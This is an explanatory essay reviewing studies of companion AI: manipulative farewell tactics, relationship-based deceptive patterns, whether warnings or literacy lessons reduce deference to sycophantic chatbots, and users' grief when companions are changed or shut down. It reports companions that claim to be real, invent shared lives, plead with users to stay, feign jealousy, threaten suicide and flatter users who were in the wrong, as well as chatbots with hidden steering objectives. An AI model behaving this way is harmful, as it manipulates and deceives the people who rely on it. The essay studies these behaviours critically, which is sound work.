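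In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so this tactic doesn't depend on an existing bond. Guilt might have more effect after a year of nightly conversations than after fifteen minutes, but nobody has tested that.

De Freitas and colleagues didn't vary what people knew about the app's purpose, so their results can't show how much users' ignorance of it helped the tactics work. It may have helped, since a user who thinks Jessie has something to tell them will ask what it is, but might recognize a tactic if they remember that the app makes money by keeping them there.

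### Patterns that exploit the wish to look after a relationship

Designers call interface tricks such as pre-ticked boxes "dark patterns" or "deceptive patterns". In chatbots, these tricks work through language, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists tone, emotional framing and social cues as the tools. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe what they call relationship-based deceptive patterns, which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act to benefit the product instead of themselves.

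Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. They sorted what they found into three groups:

- **Manufacturing intimacy.** Companions proposed marriage, claimed to be real and invented a shared life. One told a woman who was travelling alone that it had eaten at a nearby restaurant on a business trip.
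- **Fostering co-dependency.** A student told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it.
- **Violating boundaries.** Companions started arguments, acted jealous and kept returning to sex after users had told them to stop. One responded to a break-up by threatening suicide.

One woman gave the clearest example of a link to money. Her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, "and then you have to pay for more". Her urge to repair the relationship, which would serve her well with a human partner, meant she had to pay to keep messaging him.

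A study of 16 volunteers can't show how common these experiences are. Some of them had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which chats to share. The study also can't show that a company planned what they described. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from that description.

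### Does recognising a tactic protect the user?

Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants understood quite well what was happening. The traveller knew that her companion had made up the business trip, but she still felt less lonely. Although she said that its unprompted messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", she still believed that the companion wanted company, and said it probably needed it more than she did.

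*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* studied 22 adults who talked for a month to Day, a companion chatbot with aims for each conversation that they didn't know about. When researchers revealed the aims, all the participants reinterpreted their chats, and one called Day the "mastermind". Yet they went on saying that Day "wanted depth". Another participant would have preferred not to know, because knowing would make him constantly look for hooks.

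Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a much larger effect. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. About half used an interface that labelled manipulative messages as they arrived, explained each tactic and named the hidden incentive it might serve. People who saw the labels moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who didn't.

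This is the best evidence that knowing a chatbot's purpose can protect people, but it concerns advice from a chatbot they had no bond with. People who keep seeing the word "manipulation" may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Because the interface disclosed tactics and incentives together, we cannot tell which of the two helped.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered their choices. Without help, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%, although people who saw them were no better at pointing out the manipulative messages. Briefing people beforehand made no significant difference, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed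 a moderate effect.

These results suggest that the timing of the information matters. Users have to remember a general lesson about AI during a conversation that, according to interviewees in the study by Manoli and colleagues, feels real while it lasts. A warning at the right moment requires less effort from the user. But people who got one still followed more than half of the steered recommendations, and nobody has tested such warnings on people who love the chatbot that is steering them.

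### Does manipulation require ignorance?

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes "hidden influence" as the most influential view of manipulation in the field. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of it, in which an AI system manipulates people by covertly steering them towards an objective it hides from them. If manipulation is hidden by definition, informing users fully would end it.

The suicide threat is a difficult case for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. It frightened the woman who received it, even though she knew the companion was not a real person and it was obvious what the message was pressing her to do. People also openly make their friends and relatives feel guilty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt and charm as typical tactics of manipulation. A defender of the view could reply that the reason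 the product generates such messages was hidden from her. That might be true of many companion apps, but it doesn't explain why openly making a relative feel guilty would be manipulation.

Other definitions don't require secrecy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing decisions by deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as one of four dimensions, along with incentives, intent and harm. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk focuses on indifference, arguing that a manipulator chooses a form of influence for some purpose other than showing people good reasons.

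Klenk's idea gives a workable definition of manipulation by companion AI. A companion manipulates a user when it influences her choices through methods that are there because they work, whether or not they give her a good reason. Reminding her that she wanted to finish a job application tonight gives her a reason to stay, but telling her "I exist solely for you" does not, even if she fully understands the company's business model.

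Ignorance probably makes manipulation easier, but manipulation doesn't require it. Smith and colleagues' labels greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, which suggests that much of that influence depended on people not knowing the chatbot's purpose. Some pressure still works on people who see it clearly, so disclosure alone won't remove it.

### The argument that users want warmth

Companies can reasonably reply that people want warmth. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study liked the moderately warm versions best. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who is autistic, said that talking to a companion with a similar background helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A cold companion would be a poor product, and few people would call a friendly tone manipulative.

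Attachment isn't harmful in itself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had with Character.AI or Replika. It found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible signs of harm in only 10.5%. Chat logs don't show harm that users didn't mention, so the true rate of harm could be higher.

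The reply does less to defend how companies find out what people want. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations. In the four-week trial, people's reactions to a single conversation overstated nearly threefold how much more engaging they would find the warm versions. Letting users choose their chatbot's tone, as OpenAI does, helps only partly, because someone who chooses on the first day is also relying on a first impression.

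The argument also doesn't account for the farewell tactics. People who were promised one more thing when they said goodbye stayed, but they didn't enjoy the conversation any more than people who got a plain goodbye. If they wanted to leave, as they had said, it is hard to see which of their wishes the promise served.

### Deliberate design or a by-product of training?

Nobody outside the companies knows whether these tactics are intentional. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and accidental effects of fine-tuning as possible sources, but leave the question open.

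Training alone could produce much of this behaviour. Raters prefer warmth, and models also learn from human conversation and fiction, where people often beg someone not to leave. A model could therefore pick up the behaviour without any employee writing "make the user feel guilty". Relationship-seeking behaviour has also increased in general-purpose models, whose developers have less obvious reasons to want it than a company that sells romance. In some apps, other users create the characters and may write a jealous boyfriend because they enjoy the drama.

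The differences between apps suggest that companies have a choice. Flourish avoided emotional pressure in all 200 farewells, which shows that a companion can let users leave without it, while PolyBuzz applied it in more than half. This doesn't prove that PolyBuzz intended the pressure, because the apps probably use different models and the PolyBuzz test used a range of popular characters. Companies do set message limits and prices deliberately, even if they never planned for arguments to use up the free messages.

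Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk that people with no malign intentions will manipulate others unwittingly. A company may not know, for example, that its companion AI sends users pleading messages at the end of a chat. Then the knowledge gap between developer and user is smaller than it looks, because neither understands what the product is doing.

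Companies can't use that excuse indefinitely, because the audit of farewells came out in August 2025 and any company can repeat it on its own app in an afternoon. A company that finds its app pleading with users to stay, and keeps the behavior because the engagement figures are good, is choosing it for its effect, however it first arose. To tell which companies have done this, outsiders would need the hidden instructions, the training targets and the results of internal experiments.

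## Whether attachment and low AI literacy lead to deference

A companion AI can influence what people do after they close the app, such as whether they apologise to a sister or see a doctor about a pain. Users who are attached to a companion and know little about how it works may follow its advice too readily.

Trust is the belief that a system is reliable, use is how often someone turns to it, and deference is accepting its advice with less scrutiny than it deserves. Someone can consult a companion often but check every answer, or doubt its reliability and still follow its advice. Surveys mostly measure trust and use, so most of the evidence on deference comes from experiments.

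### Attachment, trust and self-rated literacy

In *Seeking With Sentiment*, Zhang and Sreepada (2026) surveyed 900 US adults who use generative AI at least twice a week. Respondents rated their emotional bond with AI, their trust in it and their own AI literacy on seven-point scales. The average attachment score was low, at 2.73.

People who were more attached trusted AI more, and this link was stronger among those who rated their AI literacy lower. Each extra point of attachment went with 0.35 points more trust among people one standard deviation below the average in self-rated literacy, compared with 0.27 points among those one standard deviation above it.

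Someone one standard deviation above the average in attachment scores 3.68 points higher than someone one standard deviation below it (2 × 1.84). At low literacy, the more attached person would trust AI about 1.3 points more (3.68 × 0.35), and at high literacy about 1.0 points more (3.68 × 0.27). The true differences are slightly smaller, because the lower attachment score works out at 0.89, just below the bottom of the scale. Attachment went with a good deal more trust at both literacy levels, and the difference in trust varied by only about 0.3 points between them.

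Higher AI literacy predicted more trust in AI, about as strongly as attachment did. Trust rose more steeply with attachment among less literate people, but they still trusted AI less. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that highly literate people scored about 0.7 points higher on trust at average attachment and about 0.5 points higher among the strongly attached.

However, the literacy questionnaire asked people about their own abilities, such as whether they could use AI skilfully in their daily work. People who find AI useful would probably say they could, and also trust it more. An objective test, like those of Tully and colleagues, might again have given a different result.

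The results for how often people used AI also fit the hypothesis poorly. More attached people used AI more often for all four kinds of information in the survey, but for health and politics this link was stronger among more literate people. Each extra point of attachment went with 0.16 points more use for health questions at high literacy, compared with a non-significant 0.05 at low literacy. Zhang and Sreepada suggest that literate users are better able to use AI for complex subjects. If so, their heavier use may be sensible. Attachment was most strongly linked to seeking personal advice, and literacy made no difference to that link.

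Trust rose more steeply with attachment among people who thought AI was riskier (0.42) than among those who thought it less risky (0.29). Zhang and Sreepada think an emotional bond may override a person's worries. But they surveyed people only once, so trust may have led to attachment instead. They also gave nobody any advice to accept or reject, so the survey can't show whether attached people defer.

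### What a flattering chatbot does to judgement

Following a companion's advice can do harm if the advice is bad, and sycophancy is one reason it may be. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When forum users judged that the poster had behaved badly, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

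The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned either to treat their behaviour as justified or to disapprove of it. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version felt more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, but the chatbot's opinion was chosen at random, so it was not evidence either way and should not have changed people's minds.

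This is clearer evidence of deference than any survey of trust, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the chatbots with a neutral one, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves.

People deferred to the chatbot without being attached to it, as they had only just started using it. In a second experiment, with written dilemmas, a warm, humanlike style influenced people's judgement no more than a machinelike one. The effects also remained after the researchers controlled for how familiar people were with AI. So neither attachment nor unfamiliarity with AI is necessary for deference, though either could still increase it.

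Attachment may be indirectly linked to bad advice, because the same design choices can produce both. In Kirk and colleagues' study, for example, the settings that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. A user could therefore become attached to a companion and receive more flattering advice from it without the attachment making her less careful.

Cheng and colleagues did find one belief that mattered in a third experiment, where people who thought the adviser was more objective were more influenced by its flattery. Some participants described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair" even when the chatbots were only repeating the participants' own views. Someone who knows that human raters reward agreement during training has a reason not to make this mistake. This is perhaps the most plausible way that knowing how chatbots work could reduce deference, but the experiment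 didn't test whether teaching people about training would help.

The third experiment did test identity disclosure. All 801 participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written them. Participants who thought the replies came from an AI trusted them less, especially their honesty and good intentions, but were influenced just as much as those who thought a person had written them.

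### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

Perhaps people need to hear what is wrong with the advice as well as who is giving it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation, in one of three versions:

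- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery warning:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery and harm warning:** the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing.

The table shows how each group differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
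|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its honesty and intentions | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wanting to use it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right (not significant) | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (not significant) | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

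The AI label had no detectable effect, presumably because people already knew the chatbot was an AI. The two fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but people still felt about as justified in their behaviour and were no more willing to make amends.

The study doesn't rule out that the warnings slightly reduced the chatbot's influence. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to rule out a useful effect only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For participants' sense of being in the right, the intervals for the two fuller warnings include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. But in the earlier live-chat experiment, the difference between a flattering and a disapproving chatbot was about 0.6 standard deviations, judging by its confidence interval. Even the largest improvement within the warnings' intervals would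 therefore undo only about a third of that difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- **Feelings.** Warnings may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The labels didn't reduce those feelings. The paper also cites research showing that flattery from a human can influence people who know it is insincere.
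- **Personal relevance.** A user may accept that the chatbot flatters people in general, but assume that in her case it happens to be right.
- **False understanding.** A label may make people think they understand the system, and so make them more willing to rely on it.

The second explanation could account for why Smith and colleagues found a much larger effect when they labelled individual manipulative messages. Users who see a banner warning that the chatbot *may* flatter them still have to judge when it is doing so, which a label on the message makes unnecessary. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, including which beliefs the chatbot promoted.

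### A short lesson and a longer workshop

A lesson has more room than a one- or two-sentence banner to explain how a model produces its answers, so it comes closer to closing the mechanism part of the knowledge gap. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text was a general introduction to ChatGPT. The lesson added an explanation of next-token prediction, examples of ChatGPT's mistakes and tips for using it well. Students spent about four minutes on the lesson.

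The students then tried eight maths puzzles meant for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, four of the eight answers were wrong, and the students had to decide whether to accept each one.

| | Lesson | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The fall in accepting wrong answers was small and not significant (*d* = −0.25), while the rise in rejecting correct ones was large and significant (*d* = 0.78). With so few students, both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accepting wrong answers runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson may have made this error considerably less common or somewhat more common.

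Puppart and Aru consider whether the students already knew about ChatGPT's limitations, since those who read the lesson didn't report learning much more about them. They also suggest that the lesson failed to change how students think, because both groups took about the same time to decide. Students who spent longer on the puzzles with wrong answers accepted fewer of those answers. But students who spent longer on the puzzles with correct answers also rejected more of those, so people may just take longer before they reject an answer.

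The researchers doubt that the lesson simply made students distrust ChatGPT, because distrust should also have reduced their acceptance of wrong answers. But it did fall, though not significantly, so general distrust fits the results reasonably well. Students in the lesson group accepted fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and were no better at telling them apart. They accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by about 14 percentage points, compared with 25 in the control group.

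Other evidence is more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced errors of both kinds. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, and pupils then practised judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later, 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot's help; 76 of them had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

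For some problems, the researchers suggested that pupils ask the chatbot a question that left out necessary information. The trained pupils used these poor questions less often (51.5% compared with 66.7%). When they did use one, they were about twice as likely to follow up (59.2% compared with 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and their final scores were slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3).

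The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 27 workshop pupils who missed the test might also have done worse than those who took it. Still, practice is a plausible reason why the workshop worked better than four minutes of reading, because knowing a general fact about language models isn't enough to decide what to do with a particular answer. Pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI and attitudes to it predicted neither how they behaved nor how well they did, which is another reason to be cautious about the self-rated literacy in Zhang and Sreepada's survey.

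Neither study shows what would happen with a companion AI. A pupil has no emotional stake in a science problem and can find out the right answer. Someone who asks a companion whether she was unfair to her sister may want a particular answer, and she has no correct answer to check the reply against.

### Could a partial explanation make people more reliant?

Ibrahim and colleagues cite two studies as showing that labels create a false sense of understanding, but neither tested this. If labels did have this effect, a partly explained system would be more dangerous than an unexplained one. One of the studies, the Estonian experiment, suggests the opposite. Compared with the control group, students who read the lesson felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works but relied on it less.

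The other study, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), asked 407 people in the UK to decide whether a fictional city should approve the budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. Participants made a first decision and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% changed their minds, depending on the version of the assistant. People who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, even though they trusted the assistant's competence less.

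This is only a correlation, and nobody in the study received an explanation of how AI works. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who feel literate may overrate their ability to judge the assistant's advice, or may follow the advice for strategic reasons without thinking the assistant very competent. The budget also had no correct answer, and the study didn't include a human making the same arguments. Some people may have changed their minds because they had heard the other side, rather than because they deferred to the assistant.

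Better support comes from research on systems that give reasons for their answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, whereas sources helped them tell the two apart. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations on their own don't reduce overreliance. But a chatbot's reasons for an answer are different from an account of how chatbots work. A model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer, so its reasons may persuade people without teaching them anything about the model.

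A partial explanation of how a companion AI works could still mislead a user. If she learns only that it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, she might conclude that it has seen thousands of quarrels like hers and knows who is usually at fault. She would then be worse off than with no explanation. The remedy is to tell her also that a later round of training rewards replies people like, which would give her a reason to doubt its verdict.

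To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign people to receive no explanation of how the system works, a partial one or a full one. They would then measure how well people think they understand the system, how well they score on an objective test of that understanding, and how often they accept good and bad advice. If the claim is right, the partial explanation should raise people's confidence more than their test scores and lead them to accept more bad advice.

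### When following the advice is reasonable

People can also listen to AI too little. The Estonian students got 43% of the puzzles right, but would have got 50% by accepting every answer from ChatGPT, because the researchers had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. Doubting advice helps only if a person can then find a better answer, and students who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only about a third of the time, not much better than guessing among the four options. However, the design exaggerates the harm of rejecting advice, because students who rejected a correct answer could no longer choose it.

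In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students ignored correct advice from ChatGPT and then got the answer wrong in 46 cases, and followed incorrect advice in far fewer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that experienced tutors were sometimes more likely than lay people to make mistakes when the AI was right. But in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, probably because they could check it against what they knew. Explaining next-token prediction to users doesn't give them that knowledge of the subject.

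It makes sense to follow a system's advice when it is more likely to be right than you are and checking would be more trouble than a mistake. This is now true of many factual and technical questions. The Estonian study used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and current models are far better at mathematics. Accepting a current model's answer to a school puzzle is usually not deference in the sense used here, because the answer needs little scrutiny.

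Advice about relationships deserves more skepticism. A companion usually hears only one side of a quarrel, and skill at mathematics doesn't help it know the other side. Sycophancy also makes its approval less informative. Suppose a companion sides with users in 51% of the cases where they are wrong, as the models did with the Reddit posts, and in 90% of the cases where they are right, a figure invented for illustration. A user who thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong asks the companion. If it says she was right, the probability that she was right rises from 50% to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51), or about 64%, so she has learned fairly little. If it says she was wrong, the probability that she was wrong rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.10), or about 83%.

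A user of such a companion should therefore take its criticism more seriously than its praise. She can also ask it to argue her sister's side, or describe the quarrel without saying which person she is. To do this, she needs to know that the companion tends to agree with her, but she doesn't need to understand neural networks. She also has to want an honest answer, which may be harder if she turned to the companion for comfort.

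## Grief when a companion is changed or withdrawn

If knowing less about companion AI leads to stronger attachment, users who know less should grieve more when the company changes or withdraws their companion. This is hard to test, partly because users of the same product disagree about whether anything has ended.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company disrupted its users' relationships with an AI companion. In 11 cases, the companion, or a particular character or model, disappeared. In the other 19, users could still reach the companion, but the company had changed the model, removed a feature, limited how much people could use the companion or restricted what it would discuss. Half of the 30 cases arose from safety concerns or regulation. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbots Doubao and Qwen lost their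 companion features in July 2026 because of new rules in China.

### A new model with the old name and memories

Suppose a woman has talked every evening for two years to a companion called Theo. One night the company replaces the language model behind Theo with a newer one, but keeps the name, the hidden instructions that describe Theo's character and all the stored notes about her life. The next evening she writes that she got the job. The old Theo would probably have made a joke about her new boss. The new Theo names the firm correctly, congratulates her and offers tips for the first week.

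Each reply depends on the text given to the model and on the model itself, which turns that text into probabilities for possible replies. The company has kept the text but replaced the model. Suppose the old model had a 60% chance of making a joke on a typical evening and the new one has a 5% chance. Over 20 evenings, Theo's user would get about twelve jokes from the old model and one from the new, so she would soon notice the change even if nobody told her about it.

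Engineers at the company could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about what happened to Theo. One might say that Theo is fine, because Theo was always the character in the instructions and notes, and the company has moved that character to a better model. Another might say that Theo ended last night, because the old model's parameters produced every joke and kind word, and a different network is now imitating them from notes. A third might find both answers odd, because the old model served thousands of people at once and ran no computation for this user between her messages, so there was never one continuous thing that could end.

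The user could say that Theo has had an upgrade, that Theo is dead, or that a stranger has read Theo's diary. If she understood the mechanism, she would know exactly what the company replaced and what it kept. She still wouldn't know which of those parts Theo needed to survive, because that depends on what she means by "Theo". The same problem arises with people. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined machines that copy a person or replace them bit by bit, and readers who know everything that happens still disagree about whether the person survives.

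Knowing how the model works does rule out some answers. If she thinks the old Theo is awake somewhere and waiting for her, the engineers can tell her this is false. The old model is at most a file in storage or a program that still responds to other customers.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reviews psychological research finding that people think a change in someone's moral character or personality does more to make them a different person than a change in their memories. By that standard, the memories the company kept were the less important part of Theo.

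*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that users of long-lived robots keep track of how they recognise the robot, what it is usually like, and who it is in relation to them. Theo's user still recognises the name, but Theo's manner has changed, and so has the way it treats her. A new model may have a stored note that the two of them joke about bosses and still be bad at making those jokes. Ru's account is conjectural, but it draws on an earlier experiment in which an artificial agent moved to a different body. The agent kept its memory of the interaction, but this was not enough to convince people that it was the same agent.

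Real users divide in much the same way as the engineers. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 posts from Reddit communities for AI companions. Many posters saw the companion as separate from the software that runs it. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". A small minority took the opposite view. One person had an "AI family" on the model GPT-4o and realised that a newer model would inherit the family's memories, but "they wouldn't be the same beings", because each model "is literally a different neural network". This user had the technical facts right, and those facts made the loss seem complete.

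### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play worldwide. It had sold this feature as part of a subscription. Companions that had flirted with people the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

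De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023, and used software to classify their tone. The forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative after it. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the 2023 shift.

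Much of this was anger at a company rather than grief. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, while posts with words linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or 0.65% of the total. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly, and 40 connected it to losing their Replika altogether. Some people did mourn, but counting every post classified as sad would considerably exaggerate how many.

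The team later added a second case, the August 2025 launch of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which many users found colder than the previous model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), written for Harvard, reports on the resulting article, which covers 54,861 posts. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. In both, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply a smaller rise for Replika, from about 25% to 38%, so the size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose and classified the posts.

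De Freitas adds that, in both sets of forums, people whose posts described the chatbot as an attachment partner more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version. This supports the link between attachment and grief. However, the descriptions and the signs of distress both come from posts on the same forums after the loss, and someone in distress may describe a relationship as closer than it felt at the time.

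### Experiments on imagined updates

To test whether a perceived change of identity causes mourning, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that the company had just updated their app. Half read that the companion was the same as before, and the rest read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some in each group also read that they could return to the original version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100.

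| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

When a companion turned cold, this raised users' mourning by about 32 points on average. In a mediation analysis, users' sense that the original companion was gone accounted for almost all of that rise. But they answered the questions about mourning and about whether the companion was gone on the same page, and someone may say "that isn't him" because they feel hurt. A wife whose husband turned cold would also be hurt, without needing to doubt that he was the same man.

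The option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning when the companion had turned cold, but doubled it, from 8 to 16, among people who had read that nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made these people wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see. If so, merely suspecting that the company knows more than you do can produce a small sense of loss.

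Another experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that improved the companion. Mourning averaged 14 among users who imagined no change and 21 among those who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. It averaged 40 among those who read that the companion could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them.

Part of that last scenario is already true of ordinary companion apps, where a single model typically talks to many users at once. A user who learns this about her own companion gains some mechanism knowledge, and the experiment suggests that this could make her feel a loss even though the company has changed nothing. She might take it better than the participants did, because they also read about 600 rivals.

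### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, a companion app, closed later in 2023. Some of its users had moved there after Replika's change in February. The company announced the closure about a week ahead, so these users had a warning that Replika's users did not get.

Some Soulmate users grieved even though they had notice of the closure. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks analysed written answers from 58 users in the days before and after it. Most described a complicated experience, both emotional and technical, and spoke of a death, either literally or as a metaphor. Many faced the closure together with their companion, and most saved its persona to recreate it on another platform. A few were merely disappointed, according to the Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works. People who felt little had less reason to answer, so the survey can't show how common grief was among Soulmate's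 users.

Futurism describes two users who reacted differently to the closure of a companion app. When Mike Hepp learned the app was closing, he asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions and used the answers to build an imitation of him on another app. A woman called Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should do the same. The chatbot told her not to, and she held a private ritual to mourn him the day before the app closed.

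Nothing in this account suggests that Hepp knew more about language models than Coyote did. Unlike Coyote, he acted as though a companion is a pattern that someone can copy. Knowing how language models work might still have made a practical difference to her. She seems to have treated one reply as Allur's wish, but a chatbot's replies are partly random, so asking again could have produced a yes.

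### AIBO and Jibo

People held funerals for robots well before they mourned chatbots. Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog, in 1999 and stopped making it in 2006. *Abrupt Termination*, in the newsletter inbetweenminds, notes that the funerals followed Sony's decision in 2014 to stop repairing the dogs. A company founded by a former Sony engineer took over repairs, using parts from robots that were beyond repair. Before removing any parts, it sent those robots to a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo for a service. By 2018 the temple had held services for about 800 of them.

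The repairers knew how AIBO worked as well as anyone outside Sony, and they arranged the funerals. They may have done so out of respect for their customers rather than because they were grieving themselves. But they evidently saw no conflict between saying goodbye to a robot and using it for spare parts.

AIBO ran on its own hardware, so owners could keep one going for as long as the parts lasted. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot that went on sale in 2017, relied on its maker's servers for much of what it did. The company failed, and in 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that the servers would soon shut down and thanking them for having Jibo around. The robots then danced. Owners still had an undamaged robot, but they lost a service that they may never have known it needed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats "vulnerability to product sunsetting" as a harmful trait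 in its own right.

### Do people who know less grieve more?

The analyses of Reddit posts did not measure what the mourners knew about AI, and the experiments on imagined updates varied the update rather than the participants' knowledge. The evidence on how such knowledge affects grief is therefore indirect, and it is also mixed.

Some mourners knew that they had been talking to software. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who had spent more and more time in a fantasy world where a female knight protected him. He deleted the app because of his family and felt "broken". "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, "even the image wasn't real. But the emotions were." Telling him that she was software would not have corrected any false belief, though he may not have known how the software worked.

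Cases like his can't show whether knowledge makes grief rarer, and neither can the stories of experts who became attached. A user who understood the mechanism and didn't grieve when the companion changed would have had little reason to post about it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues provide the best evidence for the hypothesis. They found intense grief mostly in posts that described the companion in human terms, with a personal name, "he" or "she", and words such as "partner". People who wrote "it" tended to complain about the service. If ignorance makes people more likely to see a companion as human, it could therefore increase grief. But the researchers judged both the grief and the human terms from the same few sentences, and a heartbroken person is unlikely to write "it". Calling a companion "she" is also weak evidence of what the writer believes, since the man who mourned his knight called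 her "she" in the same sentence as "lines of code".

Technical skill and grief may even go together in these communities. To move a companion to another platform, a user has to export the chat logs, write a description of the character and test it on a different model. People do this work because they are attached. One user kept loading archives of old conversations into new chats, despite knowing from experience that the companion "will glitch, and die again", and called the habit an addiction.

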